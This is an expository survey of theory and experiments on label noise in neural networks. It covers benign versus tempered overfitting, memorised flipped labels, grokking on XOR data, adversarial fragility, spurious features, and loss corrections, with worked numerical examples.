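*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon et al., 2022) classifies learning methods by the error they approach on new examples as the training set grows without limit and the flip rate stays fixed.

| Type | Error with unlimited data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The lowest that any method could reach | Networks stopped early |
| Tempered | Above the lowest possible, but better than guessing | Networks trained until they fit every label |
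| Catastrophic | No better than guessing (in regression, the error grows without limit) | Regression with a Gaussian kernel and no penalty on complexity |

Copying the label of the most similar training example is the simplest tempered method. Suppose the training set is so large that the closest match to a new cow photograph is nearly always another cow. That match is labelled "camel" with probability p, so the method mislabels a fraction p of new photographs. More data bring closer matches, but their labels are just as likely to be wrong.

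A vote among the three closest matches is wrong only if at least two of them have flipped labels, which happens 2.8% of the time at p = 0.1. If the number of matches used grows slowly with the dataset, the error falls to zero, so the method is benign, although it no longer reproduces all its training labels.

Networks trained until they fit every label behave much like the single nearest neighbour. Mallinar and colleagues trained a large image network in this way to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. Its error on new images rose with the flip rate, and more training data did not reduce this error to zero. In their classification experiments, a graph of error against flip rate approached a straight line with a slope of about one, but they could not explain this theoretically. But when they stopped training early on a two-digit version of SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the networks'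 error approached zero.

Their calculations for kernel regression, which describes very wide networks in the lazy regime, show that fitting noisy labels does less harm when the inputs vary in more dimensions. If the label noise is random with variance τ² and the inputs vary in d dimensions, interpolating with the kernel of a wide ReLU network leaves an excess squared error of about τ²/d, however many examples there are. That is a tenth of the noise variance in ten dimensions and a thousandth in a thousand dimensions. In high dimensions the overfitting is still tempered, but the harm can be too small to notice.

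### Why memorised noise can be harmless

In the signal-plus-noise model, a new photograph's noise is almost at right angles to every stored tag, but the small overlaps add up. The prediction depends on whether the signal is larger than their total.

Suppose the network's response to the signal is γ, and its response to each training photograph's own noise is ρ. In the networks that Kou and colleagues study, the ratio of γ to the sum of the noise coefficients stays at order SNR² throughout training, so γ is about nρ·SNR². On a new photograph, the overlaps with n tags typically total ρ√(n/d), with a random sign. Dividing the signal's contribution by this total and squaring the result gives

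Q = n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d)

When Q is large, the signal nearly always wins on new photographs, even though the network has fitted every flip.

Kou and colleagues prove that this quantity separates harmless from harmful fitting in their two-layer ReLU network. If Q is above a certain constant, the test error is at most p + exp(−Q/C₂) for some constant C₂. If Q is below a smaller constant, the error is at least p + 0.1. Both results require the flip rate to be below some small constant, and in both cases the training loss becomes as small as desired.

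The p in these bounds doesn't mean that the network makes mistakes on a fraction p of new photographs. The theorem scores predictions against test labels that have also been through random flipping, so even a perfect classifier disagrees with a fraction p of them. The conversion is

error against flipped test labels = p + (1 − 2p) × error against true labels

The error against true labels is therefore close to zero in the first case and at least 10% in the second. The proof of the second case shows that the response to noise outweighs the signal on at least 22% of new photographs. By symmetry, the response to noise points to the wrong class on half of those photographs.

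Frei and colleagues had already proved the harmless case for a two-layer network with a different activation function, a smoothed version of ReLU that lets some negative input through. In their data, the signal and the noise are added together instead of occupying separate patches. With σ of about 1, their bound on the test error is p + 2·exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cd)). For random flips, no method could do better, apart from the constants in the exponent. The result holds for any number of neurons, and the flips can depend on the input as long as their average rate stays below a small constant.

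Both proofs depend on the loss weights staying balanced, which keeps the flipped examples from outweighing the clean ones.

### What dimension and signal strength do

Both theorems require n·SNR² to be small, which lets the network fit the flips early. But the condition for predicting well is different, because

Q = (n·SNR²)² × d/n

If d is much larger than n, Q can be large even when n·SNR² is well below 1. Suppose n = 100, d = 1,000,000 and σ = 1, so a noise vector has length 1,000. Ignoring constants, the signal must be longer than 100 to dominate on training photographs, but only longer than about 10 to dominate on new ones. Between these two lengths, the network memorises the flips easily and still predicts well.

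A higher dimension makes the tags interfere less with one another, but it also adds noise to every input, so it does not always help. With 100 examples and a signal of length 4, Q is 12.8 at d = 2,000 and only 1 at d = 25,600. To keep Q from falling, the signal has to grow with the dimension, though it can grow more slowly than the noise.

Fitting flipped labels can also be harmless when the conditions of the proofs don't hold. Kou and colleagues trained their network on n = 20 simulated examples with p = 0.1, d = 100 and a signal of length 5. The training loss converged towards zero while the test error reached 0.1, which equals p, so almost every prediction matched the true label. The theorem requires d to be at least of order n², which is 400 here before any constants.

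Image datasets are much further from those conditions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so n² is 2.5 billion, but each image consists of only 3,072 numbers. This helps explain why Mallinar and colleagues find tempered overfitting where the theorems give benign overfitting. They keep the dimension fixed as the number of examples grows, whereas the theorems need the dimension to grow much faster than the number of examples.

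### Memorising first and generalising later

The networks so far were trained on data whose signal a linear model could learn. *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies data where a linear model fails. There are two kinds of cow, with signals +μ₁ and −μ₁, and two kinds of camel, with signals +μ₂ and −μ₂. The vectors μ₁ and μ₂ are at right angles, and every input also has Gaussian noise. A linear model that uses μ₁ to get one kind of cow right gets the other kind wrong.

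They flip a small constant fraction of the labels and train a two-layer ReLU network. Their theorem describes three results, all of which hold with high probability for large n:

- After one gradient step, the network fits every training label, including the flips.
- At that point, its error on new examples is close to 50%.
- From about n^0.01 steps (times a constant) until √n steps, it still fits every training label, but its error on new examples is close to zero.

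The first step produces a nearly linear model whose weights are proportional to the sum of ỹx over the training set. Both kinds of cow have the same label, so their opposite signals nearly cancel, and the same happens for camels. But each photograph's own noise does not cancel and is enough to fit that photograph's label, so the model has memorised the whole training set and learned almost nothing about cows or camels.

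Later steps build the missing features. Each neuron starts out active on a random subset of the training examples, which usually includes slightly more of one kind of cow than the other. In neurons that raise the score for "cow", training amplifies this imbalance until the neuron responds mainly to that kind of cow. In neurons that lower the score, the response to cows grows much more slowly. For camels, the two groups of neurons swap roles. Together, the neurons learn a rule that no linear model could represent.

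Xu and colleagues also ran simulations with 200 examples in 40,000 dimensions and p = 0.05. Training accuracy reached 100%, and test accuracy later rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. With a smaller learning rate, both events came later but in the same order. The delayed improvement resembles the grokking seen in modular arithmetic, although this network had no weight decay.

This result shows that a network can still learn the true pattern after memorising the flips. Stopping as soon as the network fits its training data would be the worst choice here, because its predictions at that point are no better than random guessing.

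The XOR pattern also does not by itself determine whether a network learns the signal before it fits the flipped labels. Xu and colleagues compare their result with earlier work by Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett on the same kind of data with a stronger signal. There, a network whose training was stopped early classified new examples correctly while its training error was still close to the flip rate, so it had learned the pattern before it fitted the flips. When the signal is weak, the noise in each training photograph has much more influence early in training. The signal can still outweigh it on new examples, because they do not share that noise.

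The theorem covers only √n steps, or about 14 for 200 examples. Up to that point, clean and flipped examples have nearly equal loss weights. The proof depends on this balance, so it doesn't show whether the predictions would stay good after much longer training.

### Fresh noise and reused noise

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* proves that test error, measured against true labels, is at least half the smaller flip rate. This bound need not contradict the results above, because each test photograph in the theorem combines the signal for its true class and some fresh noise with the noise vector of a randomly chosen training photograph.

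For example, take the earlier simulation's dimensions, with n = 100, d = 2,000, a signal of length 20 and ten flipped labels. Suppose a simplified linear version of the network responds with 3 to the signal, 6 to the noise of each flipped photograph and 0.5 to the noise of each clean one. It then fits every training label, even the flipped ones, which have a margin of 6 − 3 = 3. The table gives its typical scores for a new photograph of a cow. The photograph's noise shifts each score by about 0.5 in either direction.

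| Noise in the new photograph | Typical score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise only | 3 | Cow |
| Also the noise of a clean training photograph | 2.5 or 3.5 | Cow |
| Also the noise of a flipped photograph labelled "cow" | 9 | Cow |
| Also the noise of a flipped photograph labelled "camel" | −3 | Camel |

When test photographs contain only fresh noise, the network is almost never wrong, because a mistake would require a shift of more than six times the typical size. When they reuse training noise, one in ten contains the tag of a flipped photograph. Half of those tags point to the wrong class, so the error is 5%, or p/2, which is the source of the "half" in the bound.

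The two sets of results are compatible because Kou and colleagues test on fresh noise, while Han and colleagues test on noise from the training set. The two papers also study different signal strengths, but the example shows that the same trained network can have an error near zero on one test and 5% on the other.

### Which case do real data resemble?

Real inputs can repeat noise from the training set. A fixed wildlife camera photographs the same rocks and branches every day, and a burst of video frames contains nearly the same picture many times. If one frame in a burst has a flipped label and another is in the test set, the model can predict the memorised label for the test frame. A partial match can be enough. In the example above, the tag overrides the signal once a new photograph contains more than half of the stored noise vector.

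For the same reason, the measured damage depends on how researchers split their data into training and test sets. Splitting video frames at random puts near-duplicates in both sets, so the test examples repeat noise from the training examples. Testing on cameras or locations absent from the training data is closer to the fresh-noise case, although a new location can cause other problems if the model has learned a spurious feature. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) note that standard test sets often contain examples that resemble, and sometimes exactly match, unusual training examples.

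A large dataset can have a similar effect without any duplicates. When inputs vary in only a few dimensions, adding examples eventually places a training example close to every possible input, and the network behaves more like a nearest-neighbour method. The error can be greater than in the reused-noise theorem. Close neighbours usually belong to the same true class, so a flipped label copied from a neighbour is nearly always wrong, and the error approaches p. In the theorem, the reused tag is independent of the new photograph's class, so its label is right half the time.

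Recent experiments suggest that the network's design and training also matter. The deeper networks that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained lost little accuracy after fitting random labels. With a training recipe based on the cross-entropy loss (the logistic loss extended to any number of classes), all five designs they tried lost little accuracy. In these runs, a fifth of the cat and dog photographs had random labels, so about 10% of all the labels were wrong. If error always rose one for one with the flip rate, fitting those labels would add about ten percentage points to the error.

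These results do not establish benign overfitting in the strict sense, which requires the excess error to vanish as the dataset grows, because the experiments used datasets of nearly the same size. It is also unclear why the deeper networks did better. Perhaps their inner layers leave less overlap between new images and memorised ones.

Theory for larger networks still points towards tempered overfitting. *Deep lifts* (2026) gives an upper bound on the error of interpolating networks in regression problems where an adversary can change a fraction ε of the labels by a limited amount. With more data, the bound levels off at roughly ε times the network's width, up to logarithmic factors. The true error could be much lower, and the dependence on width may come from the method of proof.

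### Small changes that bring back a wrong label

A model with good average accuracy can still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, deliberate change that makes the model give the wrong answer. Memorised flips make such changes easier to find, because an attacker can add a little of the stored noise to a new photograph.

When the network in the table gives a new cow photograph a score of 3, the shortest change that brings the score to zero has a length of 3 divided by the length of the weight vector. If the network had learned only the signal, this length would be 20, enough to cancel the signal completely. With the memorised noise, it is about 6.5, while the photograph's total length is about 49. Without the ten flipped tags it would be about 16, so the flips cause most of the fragility. This fragility doesn't affect accuracy on ordinary new photographs, because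 their random noise almost never points in such a harmful direction.

Sanyal and colleagues prove a more general result that applies to any classifier that fits all its training labels. Suppose the inputs fall into K equally common clusters of radius r, each containing a single true class. If

n ≥ (K/p)·log(K/δ)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every cluster contains at least one flipped example. Any two points in a cluster are at most 2r apart, so every input lies within 2r of a training example on which the classifier gives the wrong answer. With 100 clusters, p = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, about 9,200 examples are enough to make every input vulnerable to a change of that size. Ordinary accuracy can still be perfect, because a classifier could be wrong only at the exact positions of the flipped training examples.

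The result matters in practice only if 2r is small, as it is for tight clusters. For the Gaussian noise in the worked example, a cluster would need a radius of around 45. That makes 2r about 90, and a change of that size could replace the whole photograph.

*Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) had already made a similar argument for unlimited data. As the dataset grows, mislabelled training examples appear arbitrarily close to every possible input. Interpolating methods fit these examples, so they make wrong predictions near every input even when their average error approaches the lowest possible. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) extends the guarantee to all inputs in a bounded region, given enough examples.

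*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) finds that a regression model can fit noise without harm to its average error, yet have an "exploded" error under attack, when inputs are altered to mislead it. This can happen even when the true function is robust. But the size of the changes and the training method matter. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove that a linear classifier trained on such altered inputs, a method called adversarial training, can fit noisy labels and still have nearly the lowest possible error, with or without an attack, as long as the changes are moderate.

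In experiments on real images, Sanyal and colleagues found that networks trained to fit flipped labels were more vulnerable to adversarial attack. Adversarial training improved robustness and left some of the wrong labels unfitted. It also left some unusual but correctly labelled images unfitted, which partly explains why such training tends to lower ordinary accuracy. Removing the wrong labels was not enough to make the networks robust, so memorised flips are only one cause of the vulnerability. In the experiments in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, human labelling mistakes harmed robustness less than uniform random flips did.

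## Do flipped labels make a model rely more on spurious features?

Memorising input noise often does little harm to a model's accuracy on new photographs, but relying more on a spurious feature such as grass could cause many more mistakes. In theory, flipped labels can increase this reliance, and they have done so in experiments on artificial data. On real photographs, most of the evidence suggests that flipped labels reduce accuracy in general.

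### Counting what each model must memorise

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, compare two linear models that both fit every training label. One uses the signal and memorises the examples whose labels don't match it. The other does the same with a spurious feature, such as the background. Suppose the background matches the animal in a fraction γ of the n training photographs, which show cows on grass or camels on sand. The rest are exceptions, such as cows on sand.

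The signal model has to memorise only the flipped examples, of which there are about pn. The background model has to memorise:

- γpn flipped photographs in which the background matches the animal, and
- (1 − γ)(1 − p)n exceptions with correct labels.

It does not have to memorise flipped exceptions. If a cow on sand has the label "camel", the sand already predicts that label. The signal model therefore has fewer examples to memorise, and the difference is

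γpn + (1 − γ)(1 − p)n − pn = n(1 − γ)(1 − 2p)

For n = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, this gives:

| Flip rate p | Signal model memorises | Background model memorises | Signal model's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 108 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 250 | 255 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 400 | 402 | 2 |

Only the ten exceptions affect the last column, because both models have to memorise the other flipped photographs. The advantage is the number of clean exceptions minus the number of flipped ones, which is why the factor 1 − 2p from the first gradient step appears again.

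Trained networks seem to fit exceptions one by one. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) applied a fixed disturbance to the inputs of fully trained models. The models changed their predictions far more often on exceptions than on examples that fit the spurious rule.

Without memorisation, flips would not help the background model in this way. Qiao and Low prove that, with unlimited data and p below one half, the best model for the observed labels is at least as accurate as any model that uses only the spurious feature.

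### Why gradient descent favours small weights

Many weight vectors can fit all the labels in an overparameterised linear model, and gradient descent on the logistic loss favours short ones. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the weights keep growing, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, while their direction approaches that of the shortest vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Because the weights grow so slowly, their direction can take a very long time to converge.

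Memorising an example makes the weight vector longer. To raise a photograph's margin by b through its own noise vector ξ, the model must add a multiple of ξ with squared length b²/‖ξ‖². The noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so these squared lengths add up. Qiao and Low write C for the average squared length added per memorised example.

Let A be the squared length of the weights that the signal model puts on the signal, and B the squared length of those that the background model puts on the background. Their theorem states that if

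A − B ≥ n(1 − γ)(1 − 2p)·C

then with high probability the background model's whole weight vector is no longer than the signal model's. Gradient descent then has no reason to prefer the pure signal model.

Suppose the background is so easy to use that A − B = 7C. In the table above, the signal model has the shorter weights at p = 0 and p = 0.1, where it needs 10C and 8C less for memorisation than the background model. Above p = 0.15, this difference is less than 7C, so the background model has the shorter weights. Adding training data increases n and therefore the signal model's advantage.

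### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers linear models with many more input dimensions than training examples, and it assumes the signal alone can perfectly separate the clean data. It compares only two extreme models. Qiao and Low point out that a model using both features can have an even shorter weight vector, so gradient descent will probably find a mixture. The theorem does not determine how much of that mixture comes from the spurious feature.

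A more serious limitation is that the argument treats A − B and C as fixed while p changes, which is not true in the simplest possible data. Suppose the signal and the background each have the same strength in every photograph, and the noise vectors all have the same length and are exactly at right angles. The shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1 then depends on the observed labels only through their average match with the signal and their average match with the background. If a fraction p of the labels is wrong among both the exceptions and the other photographs, flips multiply both averages by 1 − 2p. The model's responses to the signal and the background shrink by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

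In this case, flips don't make the model rely more on the background relative to the signal, but its accuracy on exceptions can still fall first. Suppose the model responds with 0.6 to the signal and 0.3 to the background, and memorised noise shifts scores on new photographs by about 0.12. The two responses add up to 0.9 when the background matches the animal, but on an exception they oppose each other and leave 0.3. At p = 0.25, both totals halve. Even if the memorised noise doesn't grow, the error on exceptions rises from 0.6% to about 11%, while the error on other photographs stays close to zero. A drop in worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst) therefore isn't enough to show that the model relies more on a spurious feature.

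### Tests on artificial data

In Qiao and Low's simulation, the strength of both features varied between examples, so the calculation above does not apply. They used 1,000 training examples with γ = 0.99, five signal dimensions, five spurious dimensions and 3,000 noise dimensions. Without flipped labels, logistic regression classified new exceptions almost perfectly. As they flipped more labels, its error rose much more on exceptions than on other examples.

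The boundary between the two classes also tilted towards the spurious feature, so relative reliance on it did increase. Without flips, a model restricted to the spurious feature had a longer weight vector than one restricted to the signal, but with more flips its weight vector tended to be shorter, as the theorem suggests. More training data reduced the error on all groups.

Another experiment used Colored MNIST, a version of the handwritten digits with two classes, 0–4 and 5–9. The digit's colour matches the class in about 85% of training images but only 10% of test images. Ordinary training reached 97.1% test accuracy without flips, 77.8% at p = 0.1 and 39.5% at p = 0.25. If flips only made the network worse at recognising digits, accuracy would not fall below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, so at p = 0.25 the network must have relied on colour.

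At p = 0.25, the result may have a simpler explanation than memorisation. In the original design by Arjovsky and colleagues, the colour depends on the label after flipping. If Qiao and Low's version does the same, colour matches 85% of the observed labels, while the digit's shape matches only 75%. Colour would then predict the observed labels better than shape does, even with unlimited data. At p = 0.1, shape matches 90% of the observed labels and is still the better predictor, so the fall to 77.8% is better evidence for the memorisation argument than the result at p = 0.25.

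### Greater reliance or general damage?

The photographs in Waterbirds show waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land, with a matching background in 95% of the 4,795 training images. CelebA consists of celebrity portraits, which the model has to sort into blond and not blond. Gender is the spurious feature, and fewer than 1% of the training images show blond men. Qiao and Low trained a ResNet-50, an image network that had already learned from ImageNet, on both datasets. For ordinary training they report:

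| Dataset | Worst group, no flips | Worst group, p = 0.1 | Average, no flips | Average, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7% | 61.4% | 91.9% | 63.6% |
| CelebA | 88.1% | 63.1% | 93.5% | 67.2% |
| Waterbirds+ | 81.5% | 64.6% | 90.3% | 73.5% |
| CelebA+ | 71.7% | 65.4% | 91.9% | 76.2% |

In the first two rows, each training step used equal numbers of images from all four combinations of class and spurious feature, which removes most of the correlation that makes the background or gender useful for predicting the class. For Waterbirds+ and CelebA+, the researchers divided the training images into two sets and kept a strong correlation in both, so these rows are a better test.

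Most of the accuracy lost to label flips looks like general damage rather than greater reliance on the spurious feature. Greater reliance would lower worst-group accuracy much more than average accuracy, because the model would still do well on images where the spurious feature matches the class. On Waterbirds+, however, both figures fell by about 17 percentage points, and on CelebA+, the average fell by 15.7 points and the worst group by only 6.3. In the first two rows, the average fell slightly more than the worst group.

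Memorisation may not have caused this damage. On Waterbirds at p = 0.1, the network predicted the wrong observed label for 33% of the flipped training images and misclassified 36% of new images. In a two-class task, every mistake on a flipped image matches its wrong label, so a network with a 36% error rate would match about 36% of the wrong labels without memorising any.

### Why invariant risk minimisation resists memorisation

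Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to find features that work equally well in several environments, such as photographs from different farms. The usual version multiplies the model's scores by a number fixed at 1 and measures how fast each environment's loss would change if that number changed. It then adds the square of each rate, times a constant λ, to the training loss.

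Qiao and Low work out the effect on a single example. At margin m, IRM multiplies the ordinary gradient by

1 − 2λm(1 − m·s)/(1 + e^m), where s = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

For λ = 100, this factor is negative when the margin is between about 0.01 and 1.26, so gradient descent pushes the margin back towards zero once the model's prediction begins to agree with the label. To memorise a flipped label, the model would have to get that example's margin past this range using only the example's own input noise. Qiao and Low suggest that only patterns shared by most of the data can move a margin past it.

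This explanation is incomplete, because IRM applies the penalty to the average over an environment, where examples can offset one another. A model that memorised every label would also have a penalty near zero. Even so, IRM resisted memorisation in the Colored MNIST experiment. At p = 0.25, it fitted 26.8% of the wrong labels and reached a test accuracy of 73.2%, while ordinary training fitted 74.5% and reached 39.5%. IRM also avoided severe memorisation when training lasted four times as long.

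A related method, V-REx, penalises differences in loss between environments. If the loss in one environment falls far enough below the average, the method reverses the gradient there, which undoes some of what the model has learned. Models trained with V-REx also memorised fewer flipped labels on Colored MNIST.

Neither method improved results consistently on real photographs. At p = 0.1, IRM had lower worst-group accuracy than ordinary training on Waterbirds, Waterbirds+ and CelebA+. V-REx beat ordinary training by 2.0 points on Waterbirds+ and 4.5 points on CelebA+, but did worse on Waterbirds and CelebA. On four other image datasets, where the test images came from new environments, the two methods rarely matched ordinary training.

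Qiao and Low suggest several reasons. Pretrained networks need fewer training steps, which leaves less time for memorisation. The strength of the spurious correlation differs between environments by less than two percentage points in Waterbirds+ and CelebA+, compared with ten in Colored MNIST, so the methods have little information for identifying the spurious feature. Gender may also be harder to learn than hair colour in CelebA, in which case the theorem's condition would not hold.

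### When higher accuracy goes with worse results elsewhere

Models that do better on data like their training data usually also do better on data unlike it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that fitting flipped labels can reverse this pattern.

Their theorem describes a linear model with signal features and "nuisance" features, which are irrelevant to the true label and act as input noise. The shifted test data differ from the training data only in the nuisance features. The theorem makes three assumptions:

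- The model uses k nuisance features, with weights of size between τ and M.
- On average, the shift lowers the score by at least a for each unit of total nuisance weight.
- No positive score is higher than S, and S is below kτa.

If the shift varies independently in each nuisance feature, with spread σ, it turns a positive score negative with probability at least

1 − exp(−k(τa − S/k)²/(2σ²M²))

Suppose the model has 100 nuisance weights of size 0.1, and a = 0.25. The shift then lowers scores by at least 2.5 on average. If the highest score is 1.5 and σ = 0.1, the random part of the change is typically 0.1, so almost every positive score becomes negative. With 50 such weights, the guaranteed average drop is only 1.25, which is less than the highest score, and the theorem no longer applies.

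Flipped labels matter because a model needs nuisance weights to memorise them. Sanyal and colleagues show that when the solution with the shortest weight vector fits flipped labels, its largest nuisance weight is likely to exceed a certain size. But the theorem on shifted data requires all k weights to have a minimum size, so the connection between the two results relies on simulations, in which more flips led to more and larger nuisance weights.

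The team also trained networks of different widths on Colored MNIST until they fitted every training label. With few flips, the networks that did better on familiar data also did better when the link between colour and label changed. This relationship reversed when many labels were flipped. The test labels had no flips, so scoring errors do not explain the reversal.

The largest experiment used satellite images of five kinds of site, with a flip rate of 0.5. In 90% of the training images, the type of site matched a particular region of the world. The test images came from a later period and did not have this artificial link. The team trained more than 400 image networks with different designs and settings, and found the following:

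| Training data and outcome | Relation between familiar and shifted accuracy |
|---|---|
| No flips, every label fitted | Positive |
| Flips, every label fitted | Negative |
| Flips, not every label fitted | Positive, but weaker |
| Flips, but no spurious correlation | Almost none |

The third row includes narrower networks, networks with stronger limits on their weights, and networks whose training stopped early. Both the spurious correlation and the fitting of flipped labels seem necessary for the reversal. This is better evidence than the drops on Waterbirds that flips and spurious features interact. But it compares different networks and doesn't measure how much flips increased any one network's reliance on region. Someone who fits every noisy label and then picks the network with the best familiar accuracy may end up with one of the worst networks for shifted data.

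### Why more data helped in only one setting

More training data improved accuracy on exceptions in Qiao and Low's simulation. In a simulation by Sanyal and colleagues, with 299 nuisance features and p = 0.2, more data improved accuracy on familiar data but reduced it on shifted data.

The two tests measure different things. Sanyal and colleagues created the shift after training and chose its direction using the model's own weights. They lowered each nuisance feature by 0.25 on average if its weight was positive, and raised it by the same amount if its weight was negative. The test therefore resembles an adversarial attack. A larger training set contains more flips, which the model must memorise using the same 299 nuisance features. The model ends up with more and larger nuisance weights, all of which add to the shift's effect.

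In Qiao and Low's test, the noise in new exceptions is random and does not depend on the model's weights, so its effects mostly cancel. A larger training set also contains more exceptions, most of which are correctly labeled and help the model learn the signal. Qiao and Low's result is the better guide when the model will be used on new combinations of animal and background, while Sanyal and colleagues' simulation is closer to a worst case. When they made their shift more nearly perpendicular to the learned weights, accuracy on familiar and shifted data rose together again.

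### How a spurious feature suppresses the signal

A spurious feature can prevent a network from learning the signal even when every label is correct. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves this for a two-layer ReLU network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a fresh batch of examples at every step. The signal is the XOR of two input bits, and the spurious feature is a third bit that matches the label in a fraction γ of examples.

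The network first learns the spurious third bit, which is informative on its own, unlike either signal bit. The responses to the signal and the spurious feature both grow exponentially, but the spurious response starts out much larger. Soon the network confidently classifies every example that fits the spurious rule. Those examples then have very small loss weights, so they contribute little to learning the signal, and the examples that break the rule are too few to make up for it.

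The theorem requires the fraction of exceptions to be much smaller than 1/log d, where d is the number of input bits. After about as many steps as the network would need to learn XOR on its own, it correctly classifies almost all examples that fit the spurious rule and misclassifies almost all exceptions.

If exceptions are more common, the spurious response stops growing when its output reaches about log(γ/(1 − γ)). This is the same kind of balance point as for clean and flipped examples, with exceptions in place of the flipped ones. In simulations with d = 100 and enough exceptions, the signal later overtook the spurious feature, but the network did not forget that feature.

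LaBonte and Muthukumar also use simplified equations for a single neuron to estimate how fast the signal catches up. If we add flips to these equations, the signal's growth rate at the balance point becomes

2γ(1 − γ)(1 − 2p)·log(q/(1 − q)), where q = γ(1 − p) + (1 − γ)p

Here q is the fraction of observed labels that match the spurious feature. For γ = 0.9, the growth rate falls from 0.40 without flips to 0.22 at p = 0.1, so the signal takes nearly twice as long to catch up. The network never sees the same example twice, so this delay doesn't depend on memorisation. Flips also make the spurious output settle at a lower level, 1.5 instead of 2.2, so their overall effect on reliance depends on when training ends.

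### Starting with flipped labels

Flipping labels early in training may even reduce reliance on an easy feature. In *Impact of Label Noise on Learning Complex Features*, Vashisht, Kumar and colleagues (2024) first trained networks with 10% of the labels flipped, then continued with the original labels. They used a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in every training image.

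Accuracy on test images with a mismatched background rose from 38.5% with ordinary training to 44.1%, while accuracy on images with a matching background fell from 85.2% to 78.1%. The networks relied less on the background, but their average accuracy over the two groups hardly changed.

Vashisht and colleagues suggest that fitting the flips forces a network to learn a complicated boundary between the classes, and that later training on the original labels does not fully simplify it. In one of their artificial datasets, early flips made networks rely more on the easier feature, because networks trained without flips used mainly the harder one. Early flips may therefore mainly make networks use a wider range of features. These results don't contradict Qiao and Low's argument, which applies when the flipped labels stay in place until the end of training.

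### Mistaking flipped examples for exceptions

Flips can also interfere with methods meant to reduce reliance on spurious features. Many of these methods give more weight to examples with a high loss in order to emphasise exceptions to the spurious correlation, but flipped examples have a high loss too. At p = 0.1, a model that classified Waterbirds images only by background would get about 670 training images wrong. About 215 would be correctly labelled exceptions, and the other 455 would be flipped images whose background matches the bird. More than two thirds of the images such a method emphasised would therefore have wrong labels.

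Oh et al. (2022, *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*) found that flipping 10% of the labels was enough to impair methods of this kind. They propose looking for examples on which the model is uncertain instead. Uncertainty depends on the model's prediction, not the observed label, so a flip does not directly affect it. For a simple linear model, they prove that the most uncertain examples are no more likely than average to have a flipped label, while high-loss examples are more likely to have one.

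*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested Group DRO, which focuses training on the group with the highest loss. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.6% without flips to 72.9% at p = 0.1 and 52.2% at p = 0.3. Accuracy with the paper's own method fell only from 90.9% to 89.4% and 85.3%. This method gives more weight to training images that resemble reference images with the same label. Most or all of the reference images are exceptions. The method needs a validation set with correct labels and known backgrounds.

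Another approach is to correct the labels first. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) corrects labels using those of similar examples, then retrains only the network's last layer. This method assumes that the rest of the network learned from clean data. Jo and colleagues tested a method of this type on Waterbirds, flipping labels only among the exceptions. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1% when 10% of the exceptions had flipped labels to 7.5% when 60% did.

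The counting argument helps explain this collapse. The Waterbirds training set has 240 exceptions. Flipping the labels of 60% of them leaves 144 whose labels match the background and 96 whose labels match the bird. The background then predicts the observed labels better than the bird does, even though only 3% of the training labels are wrong. Jo and colleagues' method, which could compare the images with correctly labelled examples, still reached 78.3%.

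## Can more data or a different loss cancel the flips?

More training photographs reduce the influence of any one photograph's input noise, but they can't correct a model whose best fit to the observed labels differs from its best fit to the true ones. Asymmetric flips can cause this bias in any model, and symmetric flips can cause it when the model is too simple for its loss function.

### How flips move the cut-off

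Suppose that photographs of a certain appearance show a cow with probability c. If annotators flip a fraction a of cow labels and a fraction b of camel labels, the observed label is "cow" with probability

c(1 − a) + (1 − c)b = b + (1 − a − b)c

Given unlimited data, a model that can represent any function learns this probability and answers "cow" when it is above one half. In terms of the true probability, it answers "cow" when

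c > (1/2 − b)/(1 − a − b)

With symmetric flips, a and b both equal p and the cut-off stays at 1/2, so the best classifier is the same with or without flips. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) shows that this holds for any loss, including the logistic loss, that would lead an unrestricted model to the right answers on clean labels.

If annotators flip 30% of cow labels and no camel labels, the cut-off rises to 0.5/0.7 = 0.71. The blurred photographs discussed at the start, 60% of which show cows, fall below it. The model still classifies clear photographs correctly, because their c is close to 0 or 1.

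Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derive the same cut-off and a simple remedy. The model should answer "cow" when it gives that label a probability above (1 − a + b)/2, which is 0.35 here. Training can achieve the same effect by weighting errors on "cow" labels by 0.65 and errors on "camel" labels by 0.35. If the flip rates are unknown, Natarajan and colleagues suggest choosing the weight by cross-validation. But accuracy measured against flipped labels is highest without this correction, so the validation set needs at least some correct labels.

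### Four examples that defeat a linear model

Symmetric flips can still bias a model that can't represent every function. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, prove this for every smooth convex loss that falls towards zero as the margin grows, such as the logistic loss. For any such loss and any p between 0 and 1/2, they construct a dataset of four examples that a linear model can classify perfectly. When the labels are flipped with probability p, the linear model with the lowest average loss gets half the examples wrong.

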